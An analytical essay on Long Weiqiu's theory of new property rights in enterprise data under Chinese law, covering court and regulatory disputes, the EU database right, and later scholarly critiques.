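# Long Weiqiu's theory of new data property rights and its bearing on AI

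## 2015 to 2017: disputes over company data and Long's first proposal

Long Weiqiu is a professor of civil law at Beihang University in Beijing. In two articles published in 2017 and 2018, he proposed that Chinese law give companies a new kind of property right in the data they collect and process.

The legal question behind the proposal comes up whenever a company spends money assembling data and a rival copies it. For example, a firm might pay people to collect steel prices from traders every day, then check and organize them, and a competitor might copy the whole list onto its own website. The firm still has its list, unlike the owner of a stolen machine. Nobody owns the individual prices, because they are facts, and the competitor never signed a contract with the firm. The firm is clearly worse off, but it is hard to name the right that the competitor violated.

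In this debate, enterprise data means data that a company has lawfully collected, generated or processed. Public data is held by the state. Personal information is information relating to an identifiable person, and Chinese law protects it separately, although much enterprise data starts out as personal information. An exclusive right holds against everyone, whereas a contractual right binds only the other party to the contract. The owner of a bicycle, for example, has an exclusive right to it and can demand it back from any stranger who takes it.

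### Contract, intellectual property and two disputes without a judge

Long (2018), in *再论企业数据保护的财产权化路径* ("The property-rights route to protecting enterprise data, revisited"), reviewed the remedies companies already had. Contract was the weakest, because even a carefully drafted data licence binds only its two parties, and the harm often comes from a third party who breaks in or copies the data.

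Intellectual property law binds outsiders, but legislators wrote it for other objects. Copyright covers a compilation only if the selection or arrangement is original, and a complete list of prices in date order may fail this test. The European Union created a separate database right in 1996 for collections that do. Trade secret law protects only what a company keeps confidential, so it does little for a firm that makes money by showing or selling its data. Zhang Anyi (2026), in *企业数据权独立成权的逻辑证成与制度设计* ("The case for an independent enterprise data right and its design"), likewise finds trade secrecy at odds with how the digital economy works. Long discusses intellectual property only briefly, relying on a then unpublished manuscript by Xu Shi, a postdoctoral researcher at his law school.

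Long observed that companies without a usable legal claim settle privately or go to a regulator. His two examples were from the summer of 2017.

On 1 June of that year, the courier SF Express and Cainiao, the logistics arm of the e-commerce group Alibaba, stopped exchanging data. Cainiao wanted information for security checks on parcels in SF's self-service lockers. SF refused. According to Soo, in *Cainiao and SF Express to resume data sharing*, SF said that Cainiao was also asking about shipments unrelated to Alibaba's marketplaces, and that complying might breach customers' privacy. Cainiao removed SF from the delivery options for Alibaba's merchants. Each company said the other had acted first. A Cainiao spokesman told CGTN that SF had announced the cut-off the night before and by noon had closed its data to the whole of Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site; SF replied that Cainiao had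 already dropped it from Taobao's parcel-tracking system. SF also had commercial concerns, and warned other couriers that Cainiao was trying to get their "core data", according to Air Cargo News' *SF Express and Alibaba end data dispute* (2017).

The State Post Bureau, which regulates couriers, called in both companies. Soo reports that data sharing resumed at noon on Saturday, 3 June. Xu (2017), in *SF Subsidiary, Cainiao Network End Spat Over Data Sharing*, says it resumed at noon on 3 July, the day Cainiao reached a final agreement with the locker company, in which SF held 35 percent. The June date is more likely, since Air Cargo News reported on 6 June that SF was carrying Alibaba's parcels again. The bureau published no terms, and nobody ruled on whose data it was.

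The other dispute was over an AI phone. At the end of 2016 Huawei launched Magic Live, a service on its Honor Magic handset that suggested restaurants and films based on the user's text messages, according to Yang's *Huawei, Tencent argue over user data* (2017). Those messages included conversations on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. TechNode (2017) reported that Tencent accused Huawei of seizing Tencent's data and invading users' privacy, and that Huawei replied that the data belonged to the users, who had given permission. The extent of Tencent's own claim is less clear. Yicai Global's *WeChat Will Not Access and Analyze Users' Chats, Tencent VP Pledges* reported that Tencent regarded access to data inside its app as an infringement of its proprietary rights, while Yang wrote that neither side claimed to own the messages. The two accounts are compatible if Tencent was claiming control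 over what happens inside WeChat but not ownership of the conversations. Chinese law had no settled name for such a claim.

Tencent took its complaint to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. On 9 August 2017 the ministry said that it was investigating, would push companies to protect consumers' lawful rights, and would help the two sides settle (He, 2017, *In privacy row, ministry asks firms to behave*). A year later, Long concluded that the ministry had found no real solution and had only urged companies to manage themselves better.

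Long reads both episodes as a sign that companies lacked effective legal means, but this is only partly convincing. A regulator can get parcels moving within days, which a court rarely can, so SF and Cainiao might have gone to a regulator even with a solid legal right. A property right would also have helped only after somebody had decided who held it, and that was most of what the parties in both disputes disagreed about.

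### What the courts did with competition law

Two other disputes did produce judgments. Sina Weibo, a microblogging platform, ended its partnership with Maimai, a professional networking site founded in 2013, within a year because it disliked how Maimai used its data. In March 2015 Weibo sued, accusing Maimai of continuing to take user data after the break. Weibo won in April 2016, a Beijing intellectual property court upheld the ruling in January 2017, and Maimai had to pay 2 million yuan (about $290,000) in compensation and post a notice of the ruling for 48 hours, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Court Upholds Landmark Privacy Ruling in Weibo Corp. Case* (2017). Maimai had collected users' job and education details and matched its own members' phone contacts to Weibo accounts.

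The judges required three consents before an outside developer could draw data from a platform: users must authorise the platform to acquire their information, the platform must authorise the developer, and users must authorise the developer as well. Neudata's *Chinese Weibo vs. Maimai case shows limitations of web-scraping* calls this the "triple authorization principle". The judges also criticised Weibo's own protection of its users. Maimai had accepted a developer agreement with Weibo and gone beyond its terms, so contract law was available, but the court relied on competition law.

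Dianping v. Baidu involved no such agreement. Dianping, run by the company Hantao, publishes consumers' reviews of restaurants and other local services. Baidu, the leading Chinese search company, copied reviews from Dianping and displayed some of them in full in its map and question-and-answer services, so readers had no need to visit Dianping. On 26 May 2016 a court in Pudong, Shanghai, found for Hantao under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause on honesty, good faith and commercial ethics that judges use when no specific prohibition applies. Hogan Lovells' *Hantao v. Baidu* sets out the reasoning. Hantao had to show that Baidu was a competitor, that Hantao had suffered a loss, and that Baidu's conduct was illegitimate. To decide whether the conduct was illegitimate, the court asked whether the reviews had commercial value, what they had cost Hantao to obtain, whether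 Hantao had gathered them lawfully, and whether Baidu's use was legitimate. It concluded that Baidu was free-riding on Hantao's efforts, even though consumers had written the reviews. On appeal the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court also relied on Article 2 to protect the data.

Long thought such rulings came very close to creating a new exclusive property right. In some cases, he noted, judges had made protection depend directly on whether the company had invested in its data. One of his examples is a dispute over a financial database, docketed in 1997 and decided by the Beijing High People's Court. Another is a Shanghai case about steel prices, docketed in 2012 and much like the hypothetical above. The court there recognised the plaintiff's legitimate interest because of the labour, money and time it had spent compiling the prices. Long dates the turn to the general clause to 2017, but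 his own examples suggest that judges had been rewarding investment in data for twenty years by then.

Long objects that all this remains competition law, in name and in function. Under the Pudong court's test, the plaintiff has to establish a competitive relationship, although the court read this requirement generously and treated any two internet companies that pursue the same consumers as competitors. The outcome also depends on the details of the defendant's conduct. The same court indicated that an earlier mobile version of Baidu's map, which showed a few partial reviews with a link back to Dianping, would have been lawful. A company therefore has to sue to find out what protection its data has. Zhang, who is more exact than Long on the legal point, writes that the Anti-Unfair Competition Law regulates improper competitive behaviour, and that only an independent civil right would bring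 enterprise data under the general protection of tort law. Still, Weibo and Hantao both won, so the cases are evidence that company data had some protection, though it was uncertain.

### A right for each stage

Long had drafted his proposal before any of these disputes ended. He presented it in October 2015 at a civil law symposium at National Chengchi University in Taiwan. The final version, Long (2017), is titled *数据新型财产权构建及其体系研究* ("The construction and system of a new type of data property right"). In 2018 he used the disputes of 2017 as further support for it.

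Long later summarized the proposal as assigning rights at each stage of data's economic life. In the first stage, the initial data comes from users, who receive both a property right and a personality right, which in civil law protects interests such as dignity and privacy. The second stage begins when a company collects and works on that data. The company then holds two rights. The data operation right (数据经营权) is its legal standing to collect, process, use and trade data, and the data asset right (数据资产权) is an exclusive right over the data sets it has produced. The asset right is "data property" in the narrowest sense, and Long spelled out its powers and limits only in 2018.

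Under the scheme, a diner who used Dianping would have rights in her account details and perhaps in her review, while Hantao would hold an asset right in the searchable collection of reviews. Hantao could then have sued Baidu for infringing that right, without first showing that a search engine and a review site compete.

Long gives two grounds for the company's share. The first is the labour argument of John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, that a person acquires property in a thing by working on it. The second is that if the law gives rights only to individuals, such as rights to be informed, to refuse and to be forgotten, companies that spend heavily on making data usable will lose their enthusiasm for doing so. To explain why the company's right should be a property right, Long compares data with a company's general ability to compete. That ability is also valuable,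 but it is an abstract advantage that nobody can separate from the rest of the business, so the law protects it without calling it a right. A data set is specific, like an invention or a book, and Long thinks it can be the object of a right as they are.

The incentive argument is more open to objection than the Lockean one. In his 2018 article, Long does not estimate how much investment weak protection had discouraged, and he complains that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had already amassed huge quantities of data, which they did without any such right. Locke's argument has a different problem. It may also support a claim by users, since diners wrote the reviews on Dianping. The first stage of Long's scheme partly answers this by giving users property of their own, but it does not specify their share of the finished data set's value.

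Long also thought the existing literature neglected companies' interests in data. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had argued in 1999 that individuals should own the data about them. Paul Schwartz developed the idea in 2004, arguing that people should be able to consent to a company's use of their data, to withdraw, and to object when the company passes the data on. Long regards the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, as Schwartz's theory put into practice. This is a generous reading, since the GDPR gives people control over their data but never describes it as their property, though his criticism does not depend on it. He says all three allowed commercial use through consent but did not address the company's own stake in the data once it had it. He thought most Chinese writing on data as property had the same bias.

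In Long's view, Chinese companies that need data but have no recognised interest in it find ways around the rules, for instance by treating silence as agreement, until consent becomes a formality. Individuals then lose the protection the law promised them, and companies still have no right to rely on. His account of how companies treat consent is easier to accept than his claim that they do so because they lack a recognised interest in the data. Companies might weaken consent just as much if they had a property right, since the right would make each additional record worth more to them.

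### Article 127

While the 2017 article was in press, the Chinese legislature considered the question and postponed it. The General Provisions of Civil Law, adopted on 15 March 2017 and in force from 1 October, contain only one sentence on the matter. That sentence, Article 127, leaves the protection of data and online virtual property to any other laws that have provisions on it. Ji Hailong (2018), in *数据的私法定位与保护* ("The place and protection of data in private law"), took this to mean that the lawmakers cared about protecting data but had not yet decided what data was. The sentence is now Article 127 of the Civil Code. Wang Liming (2023), in *数据何以确权* ("How to establish rights in data"), calls it declaratory, in that it announces that interests in data are a kind of civil interest, but when he wrote, no national law or administrative regulation had defined them.

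Long found more in it than that. He first noted that the statute deals with personal information in Article 111 and with data in Article 127, much as his own scheme separates the user's stage from the company's. He then considered where Article 127 falls in the chapter, which lists civil rights. Articles 113 to 125 cover property in the broad sense, from ownership and contractual claims to intellectual property, inheritance and shareholdings. Article 126 covers other civil rights and interests, without using the term property, and Article 128 concerns special protection for groups such as children, the elderly and consumers. Long concedes that the position of data between these two articles is ambiguous.

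Long resolves the ambiguity in Article 127 by distinguishing enterprise data from public data. He argues that enterprise data is an economic resource, so the law should protect it as property. Public data also needs legal protection, but through administrative rules and without an owner. The article doesn't make this distinction, and it comes after the list of property rights ends, which counts slightly against his reading. His reading depends on the economic premise that resources of this kind work best as property. Someone who rejects that premise can read the article as leaving enterprise data to competition law, which the courts had already applied to it.

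## 2018: what the proposed right contains and how it is limited

In his 2018 article, Long argues that the law should treat enterprise data as property, then spends much of the rest explaining why it should not be ordinary property. The right he describes has a core of private benefit, which gives a company a reason to invest, surrounded by layers of limits. Long writes in his abstract that it takes the form of a private right but contains an extremely complicated legal order.

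The right is complicated by the fact that one data set can serve several purposes. Long starts with the company's wish for profit, because without it nobody would have assembled the data, and then adds four others. Enterprise data is a strategic resource for the whole economy, in his view more so than land, minerals or radio spectrum. It contains information that the public has an interest in accessing, and a company must not block that access by processing the data. It can help public administration, for example when a commercial traffic product also helps a city's transport department. And some of it can harm people or the state if it leaks. These other purposes generally take priority when they conflict with profit. A major public interest outweighs the company's interest, and security has absolute priority.

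Long calls the private right a technique of encouragement, and says its final aim is a larger data economy and greater welfare. He compares it with American trademark law, which gives the mark to a company but, on the theory he cites, exists to keep shoppers from confusing one product with another. Long does not say so, but if the right exists because it is useful, the legislature may shrink it whenever a smaller one would work as well. A company would have better grounds to object if it had earned its property by labour, as in the Lockean argument Long also uses. The many limits he puts on the right fit the justification from usefulness much better than the one from labour.

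Later writers noted the scheme's complexity. Liu Wenjie (2023), in *数据产权的法律表达* ("The legal expression of data property rights"), lists "complex property right design" among the models that Chinese scholars have proposed, and cites both of Long's articles.

### Who may handle data

The data operation right comes first, since a company without it could not lawfully build a data set. Under Long's proposal, a company acquires the right automatically in ordinary fields but needs a licence or a state concession in regulated fields such as finance, medicine, justice and telecommunications. He does not name the authority that would grant the licence.

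Both versions come with conditions on personal information. A company may not collect everything it comes across or keep it indefinitely, and it must remove identifying details after collection. Long takes these conditions from the GDPR and from a Chinese national standard that was due to take effect on 1 May 2018. He also mentions that in January of that year, China's internet regulator summoned the heads of the payment service Alipay and the credit-scoring company Sesame Credit over Alipay's annual statements to users, and told them that how they collected personal data did not meet the standard.

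Long would bar companies from turning private correspondence or what he calls absolute privacy into data, even with consent. For other sensitive information, they would need consent and would have to mask or anonymise it. He is stricter than the Chinese courts were. In a case about cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser, a court found that Baidu had not violated a user's privacy by assuming consent and showing personalised advertisements. Long thinks browsing records of this kind are sensitive, and he cites the case as a failure to protect privacy.

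Later in the article he adds that only companies able to keep data secure should hold the operation right. Security measures would include encryption, staff training, regular impact assessments, a department for personal information and rehearsed plans for a breach. He acknowledges that many companies lack the money or technology for this, which makes it unclear how a small company in an ordinary field could acquire the right automatically. Perhaps it would acquire the right at once and lose it if its security fell below the standard, though Long does not say so.

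### What the asset right lets a company do

Long models the data asset right on ownership and intellectual property. The right gives the company an owner's four classic powers of possession, use, benefit and disposal, but each is weaker than it would be over a physical object.

Possession means actual control over data that the company obtained lawfully and then processed. This control is incomplete because the people the data is about may at any time withdraw consent, correct their information or have it deleted.

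A company that uses its own data internally, such as by analysing it to predict risks or place advertisements, must stay within the purpose, method and scope it described to users when it collected the data. External use, which means passing the data to someone else, requires new consent from the users and a security impact assessment.

The power of benefit lets the company earn money from its data sets, for instance by selling them on an exchange such as the one in Guiyang, in south-western China. For this power, Long requires only that the company obey the law and the rules of the market. In practice, the requirement of fresh consent would also restrict sales, since every sale is an external use. A company with records on a million identifiable customers would need new consent from all of them before it sold the set.

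Long defines disposal as storing, altering, transmitting, blocking and deleting data, a definition he borrows from data protection law. This is a little odd, because property lawyers usually use the term for the power to sell a thing, give it away or destroy it. He describes his definition as the approach of British and German law and of the GDPR, although the GDPR defines processing much more widely, to include collection and use. The restrictions concern how long, how and where a company stores data. It must encrypt sensitive data, for instance. China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure to keep personal information and important data from their Chinese operations in mainland China, and to pass a security assessment before sending any abroad.

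The proposed right also includes the power to exclude third parties, which contract could not supply. Long suggests a term of about fifteen years, but only as an example. A list of daily steel prices would probably lose its commercial value before then, while a long series of medical records might still be valuable when the term ended.

### Competitors, emergencies and researchers

Long wants competition law to limit the new right, with rules written specifically for data. The right would not allow a company to compete unfairly or mistreat consumers. He calls for rules on fair data trading and on the disclosure and supervision of algorithms.

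Long gives Google as one example. Its patented PageRank algorithm drew people to its search engine, and their searches produced data that it could use to improve results and target advertisements. Long argues that this advantage would outlast the patent, because competitors would still lack the accumulated data. This is a good argument for competition rules, but it also counts against the asset right, which would add a legal barrier to the practical barrier competitors already face.

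He has a similar worry about companies that sell data under restrictive licences and then add technical locks, which can give them more protection than the law intends. But he does not ask companies to give up the locks in exchange for the new right, so they could have both.

The right has three more limits based on the public interest. The first is compulsory disclosure. If a company's data lead it to a prediction or conclusion about a natural disaster, a serious epidemic, a terrorist attack, an economic crisis or a similar emergency, it must promptly tell the relevant state agencies, though it keeps the right to profit from its work. The duty covers findings, not the underlying data, so a company that never ran the analysis would have nothing to disclose.

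The second, compulsory licensing, comes from patent law. If an engineer improves a patented pump but cannot build the better pump without infringing the older patent, the engineer can apply for a licence that the older patentee cannot refuse. In China, the patent office decides these applications and settles disputes over the fee, under measures that the State Intellectual Property Office issued in 2012.

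Long's version for data instead covers someone who has lawfully bought a data set and made a valuable new one from it. The new set is that person's own data asset, and the original holder may not claim it once it has received a reasonable price. This does not help a company that the holder refuses to sell to, and refusal is the main way a data monopolist would use its power. Long does not borrow a closer remedy from the same 2012 measures, which let others apply for a patent licence when the authorities have found that the patentee used the patent monopolistically. He also leaves it unclear whether the reasonable price is the original purchase price or a further fee, and he does not say who would set it.

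On new data sets, Zhang argues more simply that anyone who processes data into a new form with new value should have a right in the result, so that the first holder cannot monopolise it.

The third limit concerns research. Long says the law could borrow from fair use in copyright, but he describes paid access. The company must open its data set to researchers at a reasonable price, and they must use it for non-profit purposes and not maliciously disclose it. Ordinary fair use is free. According to China Daily's *Limitations on rights* (2018), Chinese copyright law allowed people to use a published work for private study or research without permission or payment, as long as they named the author and the title.

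Long's rule is more generous than this comparison suggests. A copyright exception lets a student copy a book she already has access to, but it does not require the publisher to give her one. Long would require the company to open a data set it might otherwise keep private. Some payment for that is reasonable, though a university with little money might still be unable to afford it.

### Europe's database right

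Long's nearest model, the European database right, comes from *Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996). Sganga (2023) describes it as a worldwide novelty and the directive's most contested provision. A database maker that shows a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents may stop others from extracting or republishing all or a substantial part of the database. If the maker publishes the database, lawful users may take insubstantial parts for any purpose, and no contract can remove this freedom. Protection lasts fifteen years, but a substantial new investment in the contents starts a new term, so a company that constantly updates its database might never lose protection.

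An early draft of the directive was closer to Long's scheme. According to CORDIS's *Legal protection of databases*, if a commercially distributed database was the only possible source of some material, its maker would have had to license that material on fair and non-discriminatory terms to anyone independently creating a new work. The European Parliament's *Legal protection of databases* records that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the compulsory licence and accepted the Parliament's request to lengthen the right's term from ten years to fifteen. The final directive only required the Commission to check periodically whether abuse of the right justified bringing such licences back.

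In 2004 the EU's highest court narrowed the right considerably. The British Horseracing Board, which organised racing in Britain, kept a database of horses and races. It cost £4 million a year to assemble, according to a summary of *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd*. William Hill, a bookmaker, displayed race details on its betting website. It got them from newspapers and from a subscription service that drew on the Board's database.

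The parties agreed that the directive protected the database as a whole, but disputed whether William Hill had taken a substantial part of it. According to the European Court of Justice's *Neither the obtaining, verification nor presentation of the contents* (2004), the investment that counts is the effort of finding and collecting existing material, not the cost of creating it. The Board had created the race details itself when it decided which horses would run, where and at what time. William Hill had therefore taken nothing that required a separate investment, and it won. On the same day, the court held that the database right did not protect English and Scottish football fixture lists, because the leagues produce the fixtures by organising the matches.

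Long welcomed the directive as a first step because it protected investment without requiring originality and it bound third parties. But he thought its theoretical basis was vague, it granted few powers and it stayed too close to copyright. He also complained that the EU had never set a workable standard for how much investment is substantial. He concluded that even in Europe the database right was not a company's first choice for protecting big data.

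SF Express, one of the companies Long had in mind, produces parcel records by carrying parcels. On a strict reading of the horseracing ruling, SF creates those data, so the cost of creating them would not count towards database protection. A firm that gathered existing records from forty couriers would be in a better position. Long's right would protect both firms, because he includes data from a company's own business in enterprise data.

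Data that a company creates itself calls for caution, though, because the company is often the only possible source. Only the Board, for example, could have told William Hill which horses it had entered for a race. The early European draft dealt with this problem through the compulsory licence. The final directive dropped the licence, and the court later denied protection to much of this data. Long would protect it and bring back a compulsory licence, but only for people who have already bought the data.

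Long criticizes the EU for leaving "substantial" undefined, but he does not say how much processing a company must do before it holds an asset right. He also does not leave small extracts free for everyone to use, as the directive does.

The European Commission itself considered going further. According to Zhou Hanhua (2023), in *数据确权的误区* ("Misconceptions about establishing rights in data"), in 2017 the Commission suggested a "data producer's right" in non-personal data. The right would have belonged to the long-term users of the machines that generate the data. Many people, including some in industry, objected, and the Commission dropped the idea.

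### A traffic data set

A hypothetical example shows how the parts of Long's scheme work together. A navigation company records the journeys of 200,000 drivers in one city, with their consent. It removes their names and combines the journeys into a table of average speeds for every street at every hour. Traffic is not among Long's regulated fields, so the company automatically has the operation right, provided its security is good enough. It also has an asset right in the table, which a rival infringes by copying the table. The rival may presumably still measure the same streets with its own cars, since the right covers the company's data set and not the traffic.

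Suppose a parking firm wants to buy a copy of a navigation company's table of hourly average speeds. If anyone could still identify drivers from the table, the navigation company needs their fresh consent and a security impact assessment before it sells. The parking firm then combines the speeds with its own records of full car parks to forecast where spaces will run out. The forecast is the parking firm's own data asset, so the navigation company cannot claim it or stop its sale, as long as the navigation company has received a reasonable price. The parking firm could not resell the original table as its own work. It is less clear what happens if the firm merely turns the hourly averages into daily ones, because Long requires the new data set to be valuable but doesn't say how to measure value.

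If a university asks for the table to study air pollution, the navigation company has to grant access at a reasonable price, and the university has to keep the work non-profit and not leak the data. If its researchers also want the parking forecast, they need a separate agreement with the parking firm, which now holds the right in the forecast.

Then one driver withdraws her consent, which she may do at any time. The navigation company can no longer keep the record of her journeys. Her trips also changed the average speeds in the table very slightly, and nobody can now pick them out. Long does not say whether the company has to recalculate the table, or whether her withdrawal also binds the parking firm and the university. It would probably be sensible to require everyone who holds her identifiable journeys to delete them, and to let the averages stay. Under that rule, buyers of identifiable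 data would risk losing part of it later, and so would pay less for it.

If the company concludes from one morning's speeds that a flood has cut off part of the city, it must inform the authorities, but it may keep selling the table.

### Large firms and small ones

Long repeatedly warns against data monopolies. He says that internet giants will almost certainly acquire the capacity to operate data, and that this threatens competition. But a few pages later he recommends that the state set a high threshold for data operation rights in e-commerce and concentrate them in large platforms or specialist data-analysis businesses that have the necessary technology and capital.

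His reason is that e-commerce involves huge amounts of personal information, and small sellers vary greatly in their ability to protect it. He describes how Alibaba could use Alipay location data to tell that a customer had entered a particular kind of shop, and then advertise similar goods to that customer on Taobao. A small seller with poor security could do damage with records like these.

But the example involves one of the largest companies in China, as does the Alipay incident that Long uses to illustrate improper collection. Large companies may well be better at preventing data theft, but that doesn't mean they are better at respecting consent, and they weren't in Long's own examples.

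The recommendation would also put small sellers at a serious disadvantage. A shop without the operation right might be unable to analyse its own customers' orders and have to get the analysis from a large platform that may sell competing goods. Long anticipates part of this problem. He wants small and medium-sized firms to have access to big-data technology at a reasonable price, and the e-commerce industry to set up its own supervision and accountability. The difficulty with the first safeguard is who decides what price is reasonable. The second is weak because the largest platforms would probably dominate any body the industry ran for itself.

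He favors less state intervention in manufacturing and self-driving cars, where the government would encourage companies to share data but not force them to.

The e-commerce recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the scheme, since e-commerce is not among the fields in which Long requires a licence. He could drop the recommendation with little loss, because his general rule already restricts the operation right to companies that can keep data secure. A regulator could apply that rule to small shops as well as to Alibaba. A shop that could not afford its own encryption and security staff might hire a certified firm to store its records while keeping the operation right.

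## 2018 to 2026: the scholars' dispute over whether data should be property

Many Chinese civil lawyers agreed with Long that company data should be property, but they disagreed with him and with each other about what a company should own.

### Other designs for a property right

Ji published his design in 2018, the same year as Long's second article. He separates the storage device, the file on it and the information in the file. If someone writes on paper that a man attended a meeting, and then types the same note into a computer, there are two records but one piece of information. Nobody can remove the text from a book without ruining the paper, so the law never needed to treat the marks on the page as a separate object. Someone can remove a computer file from a disk without damaging the disk, and Ji thinks the law should let someone own the file.

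Ji would leave the information unowned. A firm that controls its files can already charge for access, so it has a reason to collect facts without owning them. Owning them would let it stop a rival from using the same facts, even if the rival had gathered them independently. Ji considers this the decisive objection. His reasons for file ownership are mostly practical. Suppose a company stores its records with a cloud provider, which pays another firm to hold them, and that firm goes bankrupt. The company has no contract with the bankrupt firm, but if it owned the files, it could demand them back.

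Ji holds that the owner is whoever started and organised the making of the file and bore the economic risk. A supplier that puts sensors in a lift it has sold may therefore own the resulting files. However, it may owe the building's owner something for using the lift, and the building's owner may switch the sensors off.

Long's asset right belongs to a company that has processed data into a data set, whereas Ji requires no particular amount of processing. But Ji's right may offer weaker protection against copying. He calls it a thorny question whether an owner may forbid others to copy a file, and one option he considers is letting anyone copy a file its owner has left open. Under that rule, Hantao would have had no property claim when Baidu copied reviews from its public pages, which is the kind of case Long designed his right for.

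Shen Weixing's 2020 proposal, as Zhou quotes it, gives ownership of data to the person from whom it originates and gives the processor a usufruct, a right to use and profit from something that belongs to somebody else. Long also gives users property in the initial data, but does not derive the company's asset right from theirs.

Cheng Xiao argued in 2024 that the enterprise should hold one undivided right, whereas Long proposes two. Liu had already made a case for a single right. He argued that if a company held separate rights to possess, use and profit from data, it could sell the right to possess and keep a right to use data it could no longer access, while the buyer would hold data it was not allowed to use. With a single right, the company would grant limited permissions and recover full control when they expired. This is a good objection to some bundles of rights, but it applies less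 to Long's two rights, because his operation right is closer to a permit to do business than to a share in a particular data set.

Liu gives the right to whoever invests in producing the data and decides how to produce it. On a review site this is the platform, but on WeChat it is the account holder, who decides what to write and delete. Liu therefore criticises a Hangzhou ruling that gave Tencent a competitive interest in WeChat data as a whole. Under the same test, Tencent would have had no property in the conversations that Huawei's phone was reading, which would have answered the question the ministry left open in 2017.

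### Zhou's case against property

Zhou, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks all such designs are mistaken. He starts from a distinction that the American scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew in 1972. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing must first get the holder's consent, at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take or damage it and pay an objectively determined sum afterwards. The law usually protects houses with a property rule, but it usually handles car accidents with a liability rule because drivers cannot negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit. Property rules generally suit cases where bargaining is easy, and liability rules suit cases where it is difficult or impossible.

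Zhou argues from China's farmland reforms that a property rule needs known boundaries. From 2011 the state registered farmers' plots, whose boundaries were known, and farmers could then bargain over them. Data lacks such boundaries, because a company's data mixes users' posts with records that the platform or its machines generate, and many firms may work on it at once. A self-driving car produces between one and five terabytes of data an hour and still needs other people's data to drive safely in bad weather. Zhou concludes that only a liability rule can work for data, whether or not a statute calls it property.

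Zhou accepts that a property rule might work in one case, when a company separates some data from its business and sells it as a package. He sets this case aside because people sold such packages before big data and needed no new right to do so. But a packaged data set is very close to what Long's asset right covers, so the argument about blurred boundaries is much stronger against owning a live flow of data than against Long's proposal.

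Zhou argues that Chinese law already gives companies more protection than a liability rule would. His examples include *Taobao v. Meijing*. Taobao sold merchants an analytics product built from its users' activity, and Meijing helped people get the product's data through other customers' subscriptions. The Zhejiang High People's Court held that a developer has a legitimate interest in a product it makes by analysing lawfully collected data, and that a competitor competes unfairly if it profits directly from the product without creative work of its own.

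Zhou notes that the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law forbid stealing data that companies keep private, and that the Criminal Law punishes people who break into computer systems to get it. The threat of prison protects a company more strongly than a claim for damages. He says a new property right backed only by a liability rule would have no practical point.

This is hard to reconcile with his previous step, because if criminal law can already protect data as strongly as a property rule would, data can have that kind of protection. The three consents in the Maimai case also had to come before the use, and Zhou himself says the ruling had features of both kinds of rule. If he answers that criminal law punishes the break-in but not the later use of the data, then it does little for a company whose public pages a rival copies without breaking in.

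Other scholars read *Taobao v. Meijing* differently. Wang notes that the court protected Taobao's labour without deciding whether the law should recognise a right in the product. Xiong Bingwan and He Juan (2023), in *数据确权* ("Establishing rights in data"), count the case among those in which judges come close to treating data as property by speaking of "competitive property interests". The judgment fits all these readings, because the court could find for Taobao without choosing between them.

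### What the Zhejiang figures can show

Zhou also relies on a study by the Zhejiang High People's Court. Between 2016 and the middle of 2021, courts in the province accepted 21 civil intellectual property cases about interests in data. They concluded 14 of them, 10 by judgment, and found unfair competition in nine of the ten.

Ten judgments are very few for five and a half years in the province where Alibaba has its headquarters. If two more had gone against the companies, the success rate would have been 70 percent. Companies also tend to sue when they expect to win, so we can infer little from the rate about those that took legal advice and decided not to sue. The rate also doesn't measure how much the winners recovered or how long they waited. The figures refute the idea that courts leave company data unprotected, but they can't establish that the existing protection is sufficient, as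 Zhou's argument requires.

The criminal figures are larger but less relevant. Of the 708 documents from criminal cases in the study, 464 concerned the offence of infringing citizens' personal information. That offence protects individuals, and a company may be the offender as well as the victim. Another 232 concerned breaking into computer systems, illegally obtaining data from them or damaging them, and the remaining 12 concerned copyright or trade secrets. So at most about a third of the documents support the claim that criminal law protects companies' own data.

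### The anticommons

The last part of Zhou's argument, his most direct attack on Long, concerns the anticommons. The American scholar Michael Heller described this problem in 1998 as one where so many people can veto the use of a resource that hardly anyone uses it. It is the reverse of what happens on a common pasture, where anyone may graze sheep and the sheep eat too much. In Zhou's example, several Chinese government agencies could each give orders to the same state enterprise, and none was responsible for the overall result until the state created a single agency to act as owner.

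Zhou then quotes Long's division of rights between users and companies, Shen's proposal, and one by Xu Ke that gives businesses the main ownership and data subjects a secondary one. Each proposal gives several parties rights in the same data. Zhou predicts that any one party could then block all the others, creating a "data swamp" worse than the overlapping patents that already obstruct some inventors.

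Long's limits partly answer this. A lawful buyer owns any valuable new data set it makes, so the number of owners who can veto a use does not grow each time someone processes the data further. Researchers also have their own route to access. But a commercial user still has no remedy if the company refuses to sell.

The users' vetoes are a harder problem, since Long requires every identifiable customer's consent before a company passes on their records. But data protection law already requires consent in many cases, and Zhou counts that requirement among the strengths of existing law, so he can't fairly blame all of these vetoes on property. Long adds a property right for users on top of their personality right, but says little about what it contains. This property right is the part of his scheme most exposed to the anticommons objection. Long could drop it and still protect privacy, but he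 would then need another answer to the diners who wrote Dianping's reviews and might use Locke's argument to claim a share.

China's data exchanges do not settle whether missing property rights hold back trade in data. The exchange in Guiyang opened in 2015 and others followed, but they attracted little trade. Zhou blames the exchange model, which separates data from the business that makes it useful, and notes that Microsoft closed two of its own data marketplaces in March 2017. Wang thinks that unclear rights make buyers and sellers hesitate, which would also explain the slow trade.

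### Europe's change of course

The EU's abandoned "data producer's right" is better evidence for Zhou. The European Commission had hoped that a right in machine-generated data would encourage investment and trade. Critics replied that sharing depends on how people organise the use of data and has little to do with who owns it. They also argued that making every contributor an owner would make the data harder to use. According to Zhou, the Commission realised it could not easily identify a specific market failure that the right would correct.

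In 2022 the European Commission proposed the Data Act, which would require companies that hold data to share it and would give them no property right in it. Zhou wrote before the EU adopted the Act in December 2023. The final version, which has applied since September 2025, keeps this approach. The user of a connected product, such as a car or a tractor, can obtain the data it generates and have the holder pass that data to another firm. The 1996 database right does not cover such data, so a manufacturer cannot use that right to refuse access.

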